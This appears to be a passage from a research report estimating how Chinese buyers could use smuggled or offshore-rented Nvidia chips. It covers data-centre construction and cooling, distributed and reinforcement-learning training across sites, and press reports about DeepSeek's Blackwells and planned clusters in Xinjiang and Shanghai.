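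### How long a large site takes

Two campuses in Inner Mongolia show how quickly Chinese companies can build at this scale. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* reports that builders began clearing land for the first campus in March 2024. The first building was running 15 months later, and the campus reached 221 MW of IT power after 20 months. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* reports that workers began clearing land for Huawei's campus in October 2023, opened the first building after 20 months and reached 170 MW after 34 months.

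American developers can be faster. xAI began converting a disused factory in April 2024 and had 100,000 H100s running there by September. Introl's *xAI's Memphis Colossus* says that xAI had received quotes of 18 to 24 months for a new building, and that the factory came with only 15 MW of power, about a tenth of what the chips needed. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) cites Epoch AI's range of just over a year to about 3.6 years for gigawatt-scale sites.

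These dates cover construction as a whole, not just the wait for a grid connection. In Memphis, the grid connection clearly lagged behind the chips. About 200,000 chips were online in February 2025, but satellite images from March showed that the second substation was not quite connected. Some American developers generate their own power on site so they can open before they are connected to the grid. The slower growth of the two Chinese campuses may have little to do with electricity, since a company short of accelerators has no reason to hurry the next building.

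A buyer of smuggled chips would probably still be acquiring them during construction. At 4,800 H100s a month, gathering 100,000 would take 21 months, about as long as the first of these campuses took to build.

### Buildings for air-cooled servers

A smaller cluster may not need a new building, because China has built too many data centres. TechRadar's *China has spent billions of dollars building far too many data centers*, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that companies and local governments announced more than 500 projects and finished at least 150 by the end of 2024. Chinese media said up to 80% of the new computing capacity was idle, and some developers were selling their GPUs.

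Many of those halls were full of unused servers, so their idle capacity was not all empty space. Some of that capacity has probably been put to use, as Chinese data centres used 37% more electricity in October 2026 than a year earlier. But there is still room, for example in the district around Huawei's Horinger campus, where about 76% of rack space is occupied.

Air-cooled eight-GPU servers suit a wide range of buildings because an operator can spread them out. NVIDIA recommends four H100 servers per rack, which draw 40.8 kW, but also gives layouts with two servers or one. A hall that can deliver only 10.2 kW to each rack can hold the same servers by putting one in each, which takes four times as many racks. A cluster of 1,000 chips would then need 125 racks instead of 32, and a cluster of 10,000 would need 1,250 instead of 313.

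Cable length limits how far apart the servers can be. In NVIDIA's InfiniBand design, the cable from a server to its leaf switch can be up to 50 metres long, though under 30 is preferable. Links between switches can reach 500 metres. A group of 32 servers, one to a rack, fits in a row a little over 20 metres long, so an operator can spread the groups through a large hall as long as each group stays close to its own leaf switches.

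The building must also move at least 4.4 cubic metres of air a minute for each kilowatt, according to NVIDIA's guide, or about 65,000 cubic metres a minute for 10,000 H100s. The air entering an H100 server must be no warmer than 30°C near sea level, 25°C above roughly 300 metres and 20°C above about 1,500 metres, because thin air carries away less heat. Hohhot and Ulanqab, the cities nearest the two campuses, are between 1,000 and 1,500 metres above sea level. Their cool climate partly compensates for the thin air, but the campuses would still need mechanical cooling on hot days.

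### Buildings for liquid-cooled racks

Air alone cannot cool a rack that draws more than about 100 kW. An NVL72 rack exceeds that level and needs a supply of coolant, which many halls built during China's data center boom probably lack. MIT Technology Review found that some were outdated before they were fully running, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's AI data center boom goes bust*. Even at Horinger, one of the three zones lacks the cooling capacity that AI hardware normally needs.

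There appears to be no public count of Chinese sites that could take such racks. The newest campuses are the best candidates because they already have large chillers or cooling towers, but satellite images do not show whether pipes run to the racks inside. Units that release heat into the surrounding air could cool six racks, but nearly 900 would need a purpose-built hall or a thorough conversion.

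Eight-GPU servers can also be liquid-cooled. Lockwood describes racks at Colossus that hold eight H100 servers each, with cold plates on the processors and a heat exchanger in the rear door to absorb the remaining heat. Liquid cooling saves floor space, but a buyer with plenty of cheap space can do without it.

A thousand chips would fit in a small part of an existing data centre. Ten thousand H100s or B200s would fit in one building like the first one at Horinger, which has 42 MW of IT power. A hundred thousand would fill several such buildings, and if 75,000 more chips were needed to make up for poor repair, the site would need 300 to 360 MW. A large new Chinese campus uses at least that much, so power would affect the schedule at the largest scale but would not be the binding limit.

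### Whether the cluster has to be hidden

Epoch AI notes that selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, so a Chinese company that buys smuggled servers from a domestic vendor has little reason to hide them from Chinese police.

The Chinese government discourages the use of Nvidia hardware. It restricted imports of the H20 after Washington cleared the chip again, and later held up H200s in Hong Kong. These measures make chips harder to bring into the country, but they do not ban owning them. Beijing's preference for domestic processors probably matters more to state-backed data centres than to private ones, and Ma suggests that China's large technology companies rely heavily on state-backed sites.

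The stronger reasons for discretion come from abroad, since publicity can put the owner on an American blacklist and lead investigators to the people who supplied the chips. An owner might therefore disclose the building but not what is in it.

A frontier-scale building is hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* points to the massive chillers that such sites need, and analysts also look for rows of backup generators and a substation. Public records add detail, such as a local government's announcement of the completion filing for one of Huawei's buildings at Horinger and the project documents through which Bloomberg found the planned Xinjiang data centres. Smaller sites get less attention. Epoch AI says that many below 100 MW may be missing from its database, which covers an estimated 45% of the world's AI computing capacity and consists mostly of American sites.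 Clusters of 1,000 or 10,000 chips are far below 100 MW.

Even thorough photographs of a site may not show which chips it holds. Epoch AI lists the VNET campus as using Huawei's Ascend 910C, which it infers from chip availability and efficiency, and labels ByteDance's role there "speculative". It estimates the campus's computing power at 123,000 H100-equivalents, based on its 221 MW of power. The same power could run about 108,000 B200s, which together would provide twice as much computing power, and the rooftop cooling equipment could look much the same.

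## Inference, smaller runs and training across several sites

Nearly every obstacle described so far gets worse as a cluster grows, so most smuggled chips are probably used for inference and smaller training runs. They could still help a leading developer substantially, because these workloads also make up most of its computation.

### The argument for small uses

The argument combines four claims: smuggled chips arrive in small lots, they go to many buyers, those buyers get no support from Nvidia, and anyone who wants a large cluster has better ways to get one. The full argument is an inference from separate sources. The closest published version is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, where Aqib Zakaria doubts that much of the smuggled computing power is usable in large clusters, since Nvidia would not service them. He adds that nobody yet knows how easily other engineers could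 fix the hardware.

The claim about small lots has the best evidence. Epoch AI concludes from newspaper investigations that much of the resale trade is small-scale, though the much larger Supermicro and Megaspeed cases may be exceptions.

The claim that the chips reach many different buyers is partly a guess, because investigators usually can't trace them past a broker. Most of the buyers they have identified are unlikely to train a frontier model. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that traces illicit trade, also found universities among the buyers.

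The lack of support matters less than the argument implies. It does little harm in a cluster of a thousand chips, and in a very large one the owner's software does more than support to limit failures. The claim about better alternatives was strong until November 2026, when the new American licence rule made it harder to rent large clusters abroad.

Grunewald and Fist give some reason to doubt the conclusion. They estimate that smuggled chips made up about 10% of the training capacity that China acquired in 2024, but only about 6% of the inference capacity. The ranges are very wide (1% to 40% and 1% to 30%), and the figures measure the chips' capacity rather than how their owners used them. The gap probably reflects China's large purchases of H20s, which add much more to inference capacity than to training capacity.

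Chinese companies that bought smuggled H100s may well have chosen them over H20s for their faster arithmetic, which matters most in training. Until April 2025, a company that only wanted to serve models could buy H20s legally, and by ChinaTalk's count Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million of them. The limits of Chinese processors also suggest that buyers wanted smuggled chips for training. According to Tom's Hardware, DeepSeek used Huawei's chips for inference but had to return to Nvidia's for training. Of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025, Grunewald and Fist found only two that were trained on Chinese chips.

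This reasoning is weaker after April 2025. As ChinaTalk points out, the H20 restriction made companies look elsewhere for inference capacity, and some probably turned to smugglers.

IFP (the Institute for Progress, an American think tank) rejects the distinction between inference chips and training chips. Shortly before the American government restricted the H20, IFP argued that developers had come to use inference in building frontier models, both to generate training data and for reinforcement learning. It rated the H20 as 20% faster than the H100 at inference. It also thought that Tencent, a Chinese internet company, had probably trained its Hunyuan-Large model on H20s. IFP calculated that this would have taken at least four months on a cluster small enough to stay under the American limit on supercomputers (about 2,700 H20s). If IFP is right, even a chip that Nvidia optimised for inference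 can train a model of roughly DeepSeek-V3's size.

### What 8 to 2,000 chips can do

One eight-GPU server can serve a useful model. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 GB at two bytes per parameter, which leaves most of an H100 server's 640 GB for users' text. An H200 server has 1,128 GB and can hold DeepSeek-V3 at one byte per parameter.

Larger groups of chips can do most of the other work that goes into a model. Fine-tuning adjusts a finished model with a small amount of extra text, for example to make it better at medicine or at following instructions. Developers also train small models to test ideas before using them in a large one. They use existing models to write synthetic data, which is text for training the next model.

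The examples in the table assume H100s at 40% utilisation for training and 10% for generating text, except for the last row, which is DeepSeek's actual run.

| Chips | Task | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Serve a 70-billion-parameter model | Continuous |
| 24 | Fine-tune that model on a billion tokens | 12 hours |
| 128 | Run one experiment with 1% of DeepSeek-V3's computation | 7.5 days |
| 1,000 | Write 14.8 trillion tokens, as many as DeepSeek-V3 trained on, with a model of its kind | 128 days |
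| 2,048 | Train DeepSeek-V3 | 56 days |

The training times are based on the rule of six operations per parameter per token. Generating a token takes only two operations per active parameter, but utilisation is lower because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. A developer would discard many of the synthetic tokens as repetitive or wrong, so the fourth row is an upper limit on useful output.

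All of these jobs except training DeepSeek-V3 divide easily. A developer with eight separate groups of 128 chips could run about a hundred of the experiments in 100 days without exchanging data between groups. A buyer could assemble each group from one modest shipment, without matching the chips in the other seven.

### How developers divide their computation

The final training run, which produces the released model, accounts for a minority of what companies spend on research computing. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared OpenAI with two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had disclosed their spending when they went public.

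| Company | Period of spending | Research computing | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of each final run from the model's size and training data, then compared it with the company's accounts. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model that they estimated cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, but this is an underestimate because the research spending still includes those models.

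These are shares of spending. The share of computation that goes into experiments is lower, because chips doing research sit idle between jobs and during debugging more often than chips in a final run. However, idle time still counts toward the number of chips a developer needs.

Final training runs use an even smaller share of a company's total computing power, because the company also uses its chips to serve paying customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) finds that OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between research and inference in 2025. If final runs again took about a tenth of the research half, they took about 5% of the total.

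Accounts of DeepSeek's efficiency often overlook the computing done outside the final training run. Gregory Allen, a policy analyst, told the House science committee that the 2.788 million chip-hours in the company's paper covered only the last, successful run and left out fine-tuning, inference and hundreds of earlier experiments. If the final run made up the same share of DeepSeek's research computing as it did at one of the three companies in the table, that research took between 12 and 29 million chip-hours.

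The Chinese companies' budgets also show how small a serious developer can be. Denain and Wu assume an hour on one chip costs $1.50 to $3.00. At those prices, MiniMax's research budget would pay for 5,400 to 10,700 chips running all year, and Z.ai's for 8,200 to 16,400. To complete its final runs in three months, each company would have needed between 4,000 and 10,000 chips. Smuggled hardware could plausibly support a company like this, though MiniMax rents all its research computing and Z.ai relies mainly on rented capacity.

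For a larger developer, scattered smuggled chips would be most useful alongside a legal cluster. Suppose a company owns 10,000 matched, legally bought chips and divides its computing between final training runs and other research in the same ratio as OpenAI. To keep that cluster busy with final runs all year, it would need about 94,000 other chips for the rest of its research. Every smuggled server that takes over an experiment or generates synthetic data frees time on the main cluster, even without a connection between them.

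Not all of the remaining 90% would fit on groups of a few hundred chips, because some experiments are themselves large. A developer may test a design at a tenth of its final size, and an unreleased model can take as much computation as a released one. A company that follows the leaders may also need fewer experiments, because it can copy what worked or train on a leading model's answers. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's claim that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with its Claude models for that purpose. The final run would then be a larger part of such a company's work, which would make a coherent cluster more important. MiniMax's ratio fits this idea but Z.ai's does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

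### Reinforcement learning on scattered chips

Reinforcement learning has made small groups of chips more useful in the later stages of training, because separate machines can generate the trial answers. Only the step that updates the model, using the scores of those answers, needs a tightly connected cluster.

Those machines need updated copies of the model as training proceeds, but the copies can be slightly out of date. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes the asynchronous version of the method, in which the answers often come from a copy two to five steps behind the current model, so the machines can keep generating answers while the next copy is being sent.

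The largest test on scattered machines is INTELLECT-2, by the American start-up Prime Intellect. It collected answers from more than 800 nodes (separate machines or small groups) to improve a model with 32 billion parameters. The software discarded any set of answers the model could not learn from, such as one in which every answer was equally good. Each update to the model therefore required generating more answers, and the machines generating them did four times as much computation as those training the model.

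The traffic is light enough for an ordinary business connection. At two bytes per parameter, a copy of a 32-billion-parameter model is 64 GB, which takes about nine minutes to send at one gigabit per second and five seconds at 100 gigabits per second. The answers are only text, and a hundred million tokens at four bytes each would fill 0.4 GB.

INTELLECT-2's model was much smaller than a frontier model, and Prime Intellect ran its larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a single location. Nobody has shown that the same division works at frontier scale, but there is no obvious reason it would fail there. Sending DeepSeek-V3 at one byte per parameter would take 54 seconds at 100 gigabits per second, which is manageable if the sites can be several steps behind. At INTELLECT-2's ratio, four-fifths of the computation in this stage could run on chips that would be useless in a coherent training run.

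### Exchanging updates less often

The final run is much harder to split between sites, because two sites would have to exchange a full set of gradients at every step. For a model with 100 billion parameters, the gradients take up 200 GB at two bytes per parameter. A 100-gigabit link carries 12.5 GB per second, so the exchange takes 16 seconds. If each step needs 20 seconds of computation, as DeepSeek-V3's did, and the exchange doesn't overlap with the computation, the run takes 80% longer.

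DiLoCo, a method that Arthur Douillard and colleagues published in 2023, reduces the number of exchanges. Each site trains a complete copy of the model alone for many steps, using its own share of the text. The sites then average the changes they have made since the last shared version and start again from the result. With an exchange every 500 steps, each 16-second exchange follows 10,000 seconds of computation and adds less than 0.2% to that time. A link of one gigabit per second would add only 16%.

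Developers can shrink the exchange further by rounding the numbers to 8 or 4 bits or by sending only the largest changes. A later version of DiLoCo sends one part of the model while the chips keep training the rest.

The saving comes at a cost in quality, because the copies drift apart between exchanges. Douillard's team found only a small loss with up to 500 steps, but the loss grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one site to eight did as much harm as cutting the computation by a factor of 1.5. It extends the trend to 10,000 sites, where a developer would need six times as much computation for the same result. Both figures fit a simple formula:

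**computation needed, relative to one site = (number of sites)^0.195**

The next table applies the formula to a Grok 4-sized run of 100 days, which takes 146,000 H100s on one site.

| Sites | H100s per site | Total H100s | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146,000 | 146,000 | None |
| 8 | 27,000 | 219,000 | 50% |
| 28 | 10,000 | 280,000 | 92% |
| about 490 | 1,000 | 490,000 | 234% |

The last two rows extrapolate far beyond the eight sites in the experiments and could be badly wrong. If the last row is right, its training run would use about three-quarters of the chips that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. Splitting the run makes each site easier to build but worsens the chip shortage.

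Sites also have a minimum size, because each one normally has to hold a full copy of the model. Training usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter for the parameters themselves, the gradients and the software's records of past changes. At that rate, a copy of a model as large as DeepSeek-V3 needs at least 134 H100s, or 17 servers. Some developers avoid this limit by splitting the model between sites, but then data must cross the slow links within each training step.

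DiLoCo suits a buyer with mismatched or unreliable hardware. One site could use H100s and another B200s, with the faster site running more steps or processing more text. A failed chip stops only its own site, at least until the next exchange. This could help a lot, because a 100,000-chip cluster with ordinary restart software does useful work only 55% of the time, compared with 89% for 10,000 chips. The gain from splitting the cluster into ten sites is about as large as the formula's penalty for doing so. In practice the gain would be smaller, since every site has to wait for whichever one lost the most time. Epoch AI notes that Google DeepMind and Meta have studied these methods partly to reuse older hardware and cope with failures.

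### The largest runs over the internet

The models developers have trained this way are tiny by frontier standards. INTELLECT-1, also by Prime Intellect, has 10 billion parameters and took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, which 18 H100s could do in 100 days at 40% utilisation. It used 30 clusters of eight GPUs, with up to 14 online at once, according to *I can do it with a distributed heart*. Each cluster trained alone for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent seven minutes exchanging updates with the others, so communication took about 16% of the run.

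By December 2025 the largest such runs had reached 6 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4. The most powerful active network that Epoch AI found was Templar, which its operator, Covenant AI, was using to train a 72-billion-parameter model. Templar was about as fast as 2,300 H100s running at 40% utilisation.

Training runs over the internet have grown in scale about twentyfold a year since 2020, while frontier training has grown fivefold a year. Epoch AI calculates that closing the gap would take five and a half years if both trends continued, and doubts that internet training will catch up this decade. It thinks the methods could work at frontier scale and that the main difficulty is getting enough chips. A buyer of smuggled chips would face the same difficulty, having to gather them from brokers, as an internet run would have to gather them from volunteers a few at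 a time.

### Linking large sites with fibre

A company with several large sites can avoid DiLoCo's loss of quality by connecting them with dedicated optical fibre and averaging at every step. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes this approach, which suits the biggest cloud companies, from training by communities over the internet.

Some companies already train models across several sites on a modest scale. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* reports that Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across nearby data-centre buildings, and that Nvidia tested the approach on a 340-billion-parameter model using two data centres 1,000 km apart.

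Epoch AI then works through a much larger case, with 23 American sites drawing 10 gigawatts in total and connected by 4,800 km of fibre. The hypothetical training run is about 100 times as large as Grok 4's, for a model with 72 trillion parameters. Each step takes about five seconds of computation. A signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network, and with enough fibre the full exchange of data between sites takes about 220 milliseconds. Training would take at most 5% longer than on one site. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

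Two sites 1,000 km apart in China would need far less. To exchange the 200 GB of gradients in one second, or 5% of a 20-second step, they would need a link of 1.6 terabits per second. By Epoch AI's figures, a single pair of fibres can carry about 51 terabits per second. If the two sites together had 100,000 H100s and each step took only one second, the exchange would have to finish in 50 milliseconds to stay at 5%. The signal would take 10 of those milliseconds to travel, so the link would need 40 terabits per second, which one pair could still carry. At Epoch AI's American prices, laying the cable would cost about $53 million, compared with about $5 billion for the chips on the black market.

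So fibre would let an owner combine several mid-sized sites without much loss of speed. But the owner would still need as many chips as for a single campus, would have to control all the sites, and would have more equipment that could fail. Epoch AI expects American companies to prefer single campuses until they run short of power in one place. China has plenty of power, so a developer there has less reason to split a run, though it might still do so if suitable buildings were scarce.

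### Renting a large cluster abroad

For most of the period in which smuggling grew, Chinese companies could rent modern clusters in other countries. ChinaTalk's median estimate is that they had remote access to 1.03 million H100-equivalents, more than twice its estimate of 452,000 for smuggled chips. The remote-access estimate ranges from 600,000 to 1.8 million, and Zakaria calls it the most uncertain part of his count. Like the smuggled total, it combines many separate sites and customers.

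Zakaria thinks latency would probably prevent Chinese companies from using these chips for large-scale training. A reader disputes this in a comment under the article and is right on the technical point. The chips in a training run exchange data with each other inside the data centre, so their distance from the engineers hardly matters. The company sends the training data there once and gets the finished model back. The reader suggests that Chinese restrictions on sending users' data abroad are a bigger problem.

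Huang and Lin (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* that four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia in early March, each carrying 15 hard drives of data in their suitcases. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre. The engineers loaded the data onto the servers, planning to train a model there and take it home. Malaysia's government said it was checking the account, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025).

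The drives held 80 terabytes altogether. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* gives a total of 4.8 petabytes, apparently because it assigned 80 terabytes to each drive. At eight chips per server, 300 servers would hold 2,400 chips. If these were H100s, in 100 days they could do about two and a half times the computation of DeepSeek-V3's final training run. The company got a cluster of that size without importing or repairing any chips.

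A later case involved more powerful hardware. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the Indonesian telecommunications company Indosat had bought 32 GB200 NVL72 racks for about $100 million from Aivres, an American server maker. Before the sale, Aivres had helped Indosat find a customer for them, the Shanghai start-up INF Tech. The racks contain 2,304 Blackwell chips, with the computing power of about 5,200 H100s. Indosat paid about $43,000 per chip, compared with a reported black-market price of about $67,000 for B200s in servers. INF Tech would also have had to pay Indosat's margin, but it did not have to buy the machines outright.

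Summaries of the report disagree about where the racks are. PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia* says they reached China and were in place by October. Tom's Hardware describes the arrangement as a rental from Indosat, Fudzilla calls it "the Jakarta case", and ChinaTalk counts INF Tech's chips among those that Chinese companies use abroad. But PC Gamer also reports that export lawyers considered the deal consistent with American rules, which they could hardly have said about Blackwell racks shipped to China without a licence. The racks are almost certainly in Indonesia, and this is a case of offshore rental, not smuggling.

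INF Tech wanted the chips to train models for finance and scientific research, according to PC Gamer's summary. That many chips could support a strong specialist developer but are far short of frontier scale. Much larger sites exist nearby. Epoch AI's *Oracle Batam* estimates that one Indonesian data centre has 84,000 H100-equivalents, more than half of what a Grok 4-sized run needs, though it does not identify the tenant. The largest item in ChinaTalk's estimate is a cluster that ByteDance uses at an Oracle site in Johor, Malaysia.

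The availability of such clusters may help explain why Wu and Olcott found that smuggled servers went mainly to independent data-centre operators. But a leading developer might still have preferred hardware in China, for instance to keep sensitive data in the country or to avoid losing access if American policy changed.

American policy changed in November 2026. The Malaysian cluster would have had more than three times as many servers as the new rule allows without a licence, and INF Tech's racks have about seven times the computing power it permits. If the Bureau of Industry and Security refuses most licences, some developers that rented such clusters may switch to Huawei's processors, and others to smuggled chips.

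## Reports of large clusters built from smuggled chips

None of the main press reports documents a frontier-scale cluster of smuggled chips in operation. DeepSeek allegedly has several thousand smuggled Blackwells, the largest group reported to be in use. Reporters found plans for a complex in Xinjiang that would come close to frontier scale, but they did not find the chips. Loan documents identify the models of about a thousand chips at a data centre in Shanghai.

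### DeepSeek's Blackwells

Six unnamed people told The Information for a December 2025 report that DeepSeek was developing its next major model on several thousand smuggled Blackwells. They said the chips first went to data centres in countries that could legally buy them, then entered China as dismantled servers. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) adds that server companies had inspected the equipment before it was dismantled and taken into China. If so, passing an inspection abroad is weak evidence of where the chips were later.

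Nvidia dismissed the chip-smuggling allegations against DeepSeek as far-fetched but promised to investigate any credible tip (Alleyne, 2025, *Nvidia Denies ‘Far-Fetched’ Claims as Chip-Smuggling Allegations Target China’s DeepSeek*).

A senior Trump administration official made a similar claim two months later, telling Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwells that were "likely clustered" at its data centre in Inner Mongolia (*China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026). The official did not say how many chips were there and would not explain how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained them. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters, and Nvidia declined to comment. The Chinese embassy in Washington criticised American export controls but did not address the claim.

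An official may have seen intelligence that reporters will never see, so the statement deserves some weight. But nobody outside the government can check it, and it may rest partly on the same people who spoke to The Information. It was also politically useful, and two former White House officials immediately cited it as a reason to keep American chips out of China. "Clustered" could mean that the chips work as one machine or only that they are in one place.

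The official also expected DeepSeek to remove technical indicators that might reveal its use of American chips. That may well be right, but it makes the claim hard to disprove, because a model released without any trace of Blackwells would be equally consistent with DeepSeek having used them and not having used them. The model's quality would not settle the question either. The official thought DeepSeek had probably also relied on distillation, which means using other companies' models to help train its own, so a good model could come from fewer chips than its performance suggests.

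### What several thousand Blackwells could do

The sizing formula shows how much would be at stake if the reports are true. For 5,000 B200s running for 100 days at 40% utilisation, it gives:

**5,000 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds = 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP**

"Several thousand" is vague, so the table also gives a lower and a higher reading.

| B200s | FLOP in 100 days | Compared with DeepSeek-V3 | Share of a Grok 4-sized run |
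|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 2.3 × 10²⁵ | 7 times | 5% |
| 5,000 | 3.9 × 10²⁵ | 12 times | 8% |
| 9,000 | 7.0 × 10²⁵ | 21 times | 14% |

The figure in the middle row is close to Epoch AI's estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It would fall to 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the utilisation DeepSeek achieved with V3, which was about a third. Either figure would be a large step up for DeepSeek but still far from the frontier. A cluster of 5,000 B200s would take three and a half years to match Grok 4's training run.

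A cluster of this size is well within a capable Chinese company's abilities. It would need 625 eight-GPU servers, which would cost about $335 million at the reported black-market price. Its 5,000 GPUs would be a little over 3% of the Blackwells smuggled into China in 2025, going by Epoch AI's median estimate. The site would draw 12 to 14 MW, too little to stand out in satellite images. Dismantling and rebuilding the servers might make them less reliable, but even at twice the per-GPU failure rate of Meta's Llama 3.1 run, the cluster would fail only about once every five hours.

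DeepSeek also has relevant experience. It has already trained a leading model on 2,048 chips, and its published network design has room for 16,384. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Worked to 'Co-Design' DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) describes a letter from John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House China committee. Moolenaar wrote that Nvidia had given DeepSeek technical support with its earlier H800 chips, in what Nvidia called an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks and hardware". DeepSeek could not openly ask for such help with smuggled Blackwells, but its engineers would still have what they learned from the earlier work.

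So if DeepSeek has the chips, it can very probably join them. The doubt is about whether it has them, and how many.

### The claim of 50,000 Hoppers

According to an older claim, DeepSeek had far more chips. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* states, without citing a source, that DeepSeek trained its R1 model on a cluster of 50,000 Hopper chips (30,000 H20s, 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s).

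DeepSeek may have had access to that many chips, but it is unlikely to have used them as one cluster. If the work were split equally, the faster chips would have to wait for the H20s, and the 50,000 chips would reach only 31% of their combined speed. The 20,000 H800s and H100s alone would be more than two and a half times as fast as all 50,000 together. It would make more sense to use the H20s for inference and generating training data.

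Most of these chips would also have been legal if DeepSeek bought the H800s before they needed a licence. The H20s did not yet need one when DeepSeek released R1. Only the 10,000 H100s would have needed a licence throughout, and the claim does not establish that they were in China.

### The plans in Xinjiang and Qinghai

In July 2025 Bloomberg reported on 39 data centres planned in Xinjiang and Qinghai, in western China. They were expected to use more than 115,000 H100s and H200s in over 14,000 servers. Bloomberg drew on investment approvals, tenders and company filings. According to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* (2025), local governments approved all 39 projects in the last quarter of 2024. By June 2025 at least seven were under construction or had secured tenders for AI computing services.

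About 70% of the computing power was to go to one government-backed complex near Yiwu, in the Gobi Desert. Tom's Hardware converts this share to about 80,500 chips. If they were all H100s in one cluster, they could do 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, and could match the total compute of Grok 4's training run in about six months. This plan comes closer to the frontier than any other in these reports.

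It is not clear, though, that the complex would be a single cluster. Tom's Hardware calls it one state-owned data centre, while RCR Wireless describes a compound that accounts for most of the computing power across the developments. If several companies each built a building there, the chips would share little more than a power supply.

Only one project has a known customer, and that customer's business suggests the chips were meant for smaller jobs than training a frontier model. Nyocor, an energy company from Tianjin, planned to install 250 H100 servers in a first phase and 625 in total, or about 5,000 chips. The Decoder reports that Nyocor meant to lease the first 250 to Infinigence AI, which wants to supply computing power much as a utility supplies water. Such a business would probably divide the servers among many customers.

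The biggest gap is the source of the chips, which the project documents do not explain. Bloomberg found no direct evidence of a central buyer. People familiar with US investigations told Bloomberg they doubted any network could smuggle more than 100,000 high-end chips. US officials estimated at the time that about 25,000 restricted chips had reached China, enough to fill less than a third of the Yiwu complex.

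That estimate now looks much too low. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2024 alone is 159,000 H100-equivalents, and prosecutors have since brought the Supermicro case. Even so, by Epoch AI's median, 80,500 chips would be more than half of the older chips smuggled into China in 2025, and hundreds of other buyers also wanted them.

The Xinjiang government did not comment. Nvidia told Bloomberg that asking for restricted GPUs online is very different from building a working data centre. Nvidia has an obvious interest in saying this, but the many unfinished data-centre projects elsewhere in China support it. Xinjiang officials also gave developers a reason to file ambitious plans by offering benefits that included a 20% discount on electricity.

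Xinjiang already had one large site. Government statements put its capacity at 24,000 petaFLOP/s, which Tom's Hardware equates to about 12,000 H100s. That conversion uses the H100's advertised speed; at the chip's dense speed, the capacity would equal about 24,000 H100s. The petaFLOP/s figure also doesn't indicate who made the chips.

Now that some H200s have reached China legally, finding them at Yiwu would no longer show that its builders had turned to smugglers.

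### Tenders, contracts and invoices

Much of the public evidence about restricted chips in China comes from purchasing records, which vary considerably in strength. A tender shows only that someone wants to buy a product. An awarded contract also names a seller, who may still fail to deliver. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) distinguishes between the two. One of its awarded contracts is for four A100s, bought by a state research institute under China's industry ministry. The purchase is believable because it is so small, but it provides no evidence about clusters.

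Even a completed purchase may be legal. *China acquired recently banned Nvidia chips in Super Micro, Dell servers* (Baptista, Potkin and Cherney, Reuters, April 2024) reported that ten Chinese institutions had acquired restricted chips through tenders fulfilled after the rules tightened in November 2023. The sellers were 11 little-known retailers, and the reporters could not determine whether they were selling stock from before the change. Nvidia said the products had been widely available by the time the rules changed. Supermicro said its servers in the tenders were older or general-purpose models that could not handle the largest AI jobs.

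Tax invoices are better evidence, because they record a sale. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs* describes invoices showing that Sharetronic, a Chinese company that sells and rents AI servers, sold 276 Supermicro servers and 32 Dell servers to a subsidiary in Shenzhen for $92 million. With eight chips each, the servers would hold about 2,460 chips, enough for a cluster slightly larger than the one that trained DeepSeek-V3. Bloomberg, which found the invoices, could not determine which chips were inside or where they came from, but reported that all the possible chips were under export controls at the time. The invoices do not show whether the subsidiary connected the servers or rented them out one by one.

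### The Yangtze River Delta Project

The best-documented site is a data centre in Shanghai called the Yangtze River Delta Project. Companies with ties to Alice Huang, who founded Megaspeed, have equipment there. In 2024 Megaspeed showed investors a rendering of the site as its largest data centre, without naming the country. Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed sent hardware to the site, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

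Bloomberg published two investigations of the site in November 2026, based on documents that companies filed when they used servers as security for loans. Engadget's *Bloomberg details web of Chinese AI companies with smuggled NVIDIA chips* summarises the first, and The Straits Times carried the second. The table adds up the hardware, assuming eight chips in each ordinary server.

| Company | Hardware | Chips |
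|---|---|---|
| Shanghai Longjie | 52 Supermicro servers with H100s or H200s | 416 |
| Shanghai Longjie | 22 Dell servers with H800s | 176 |
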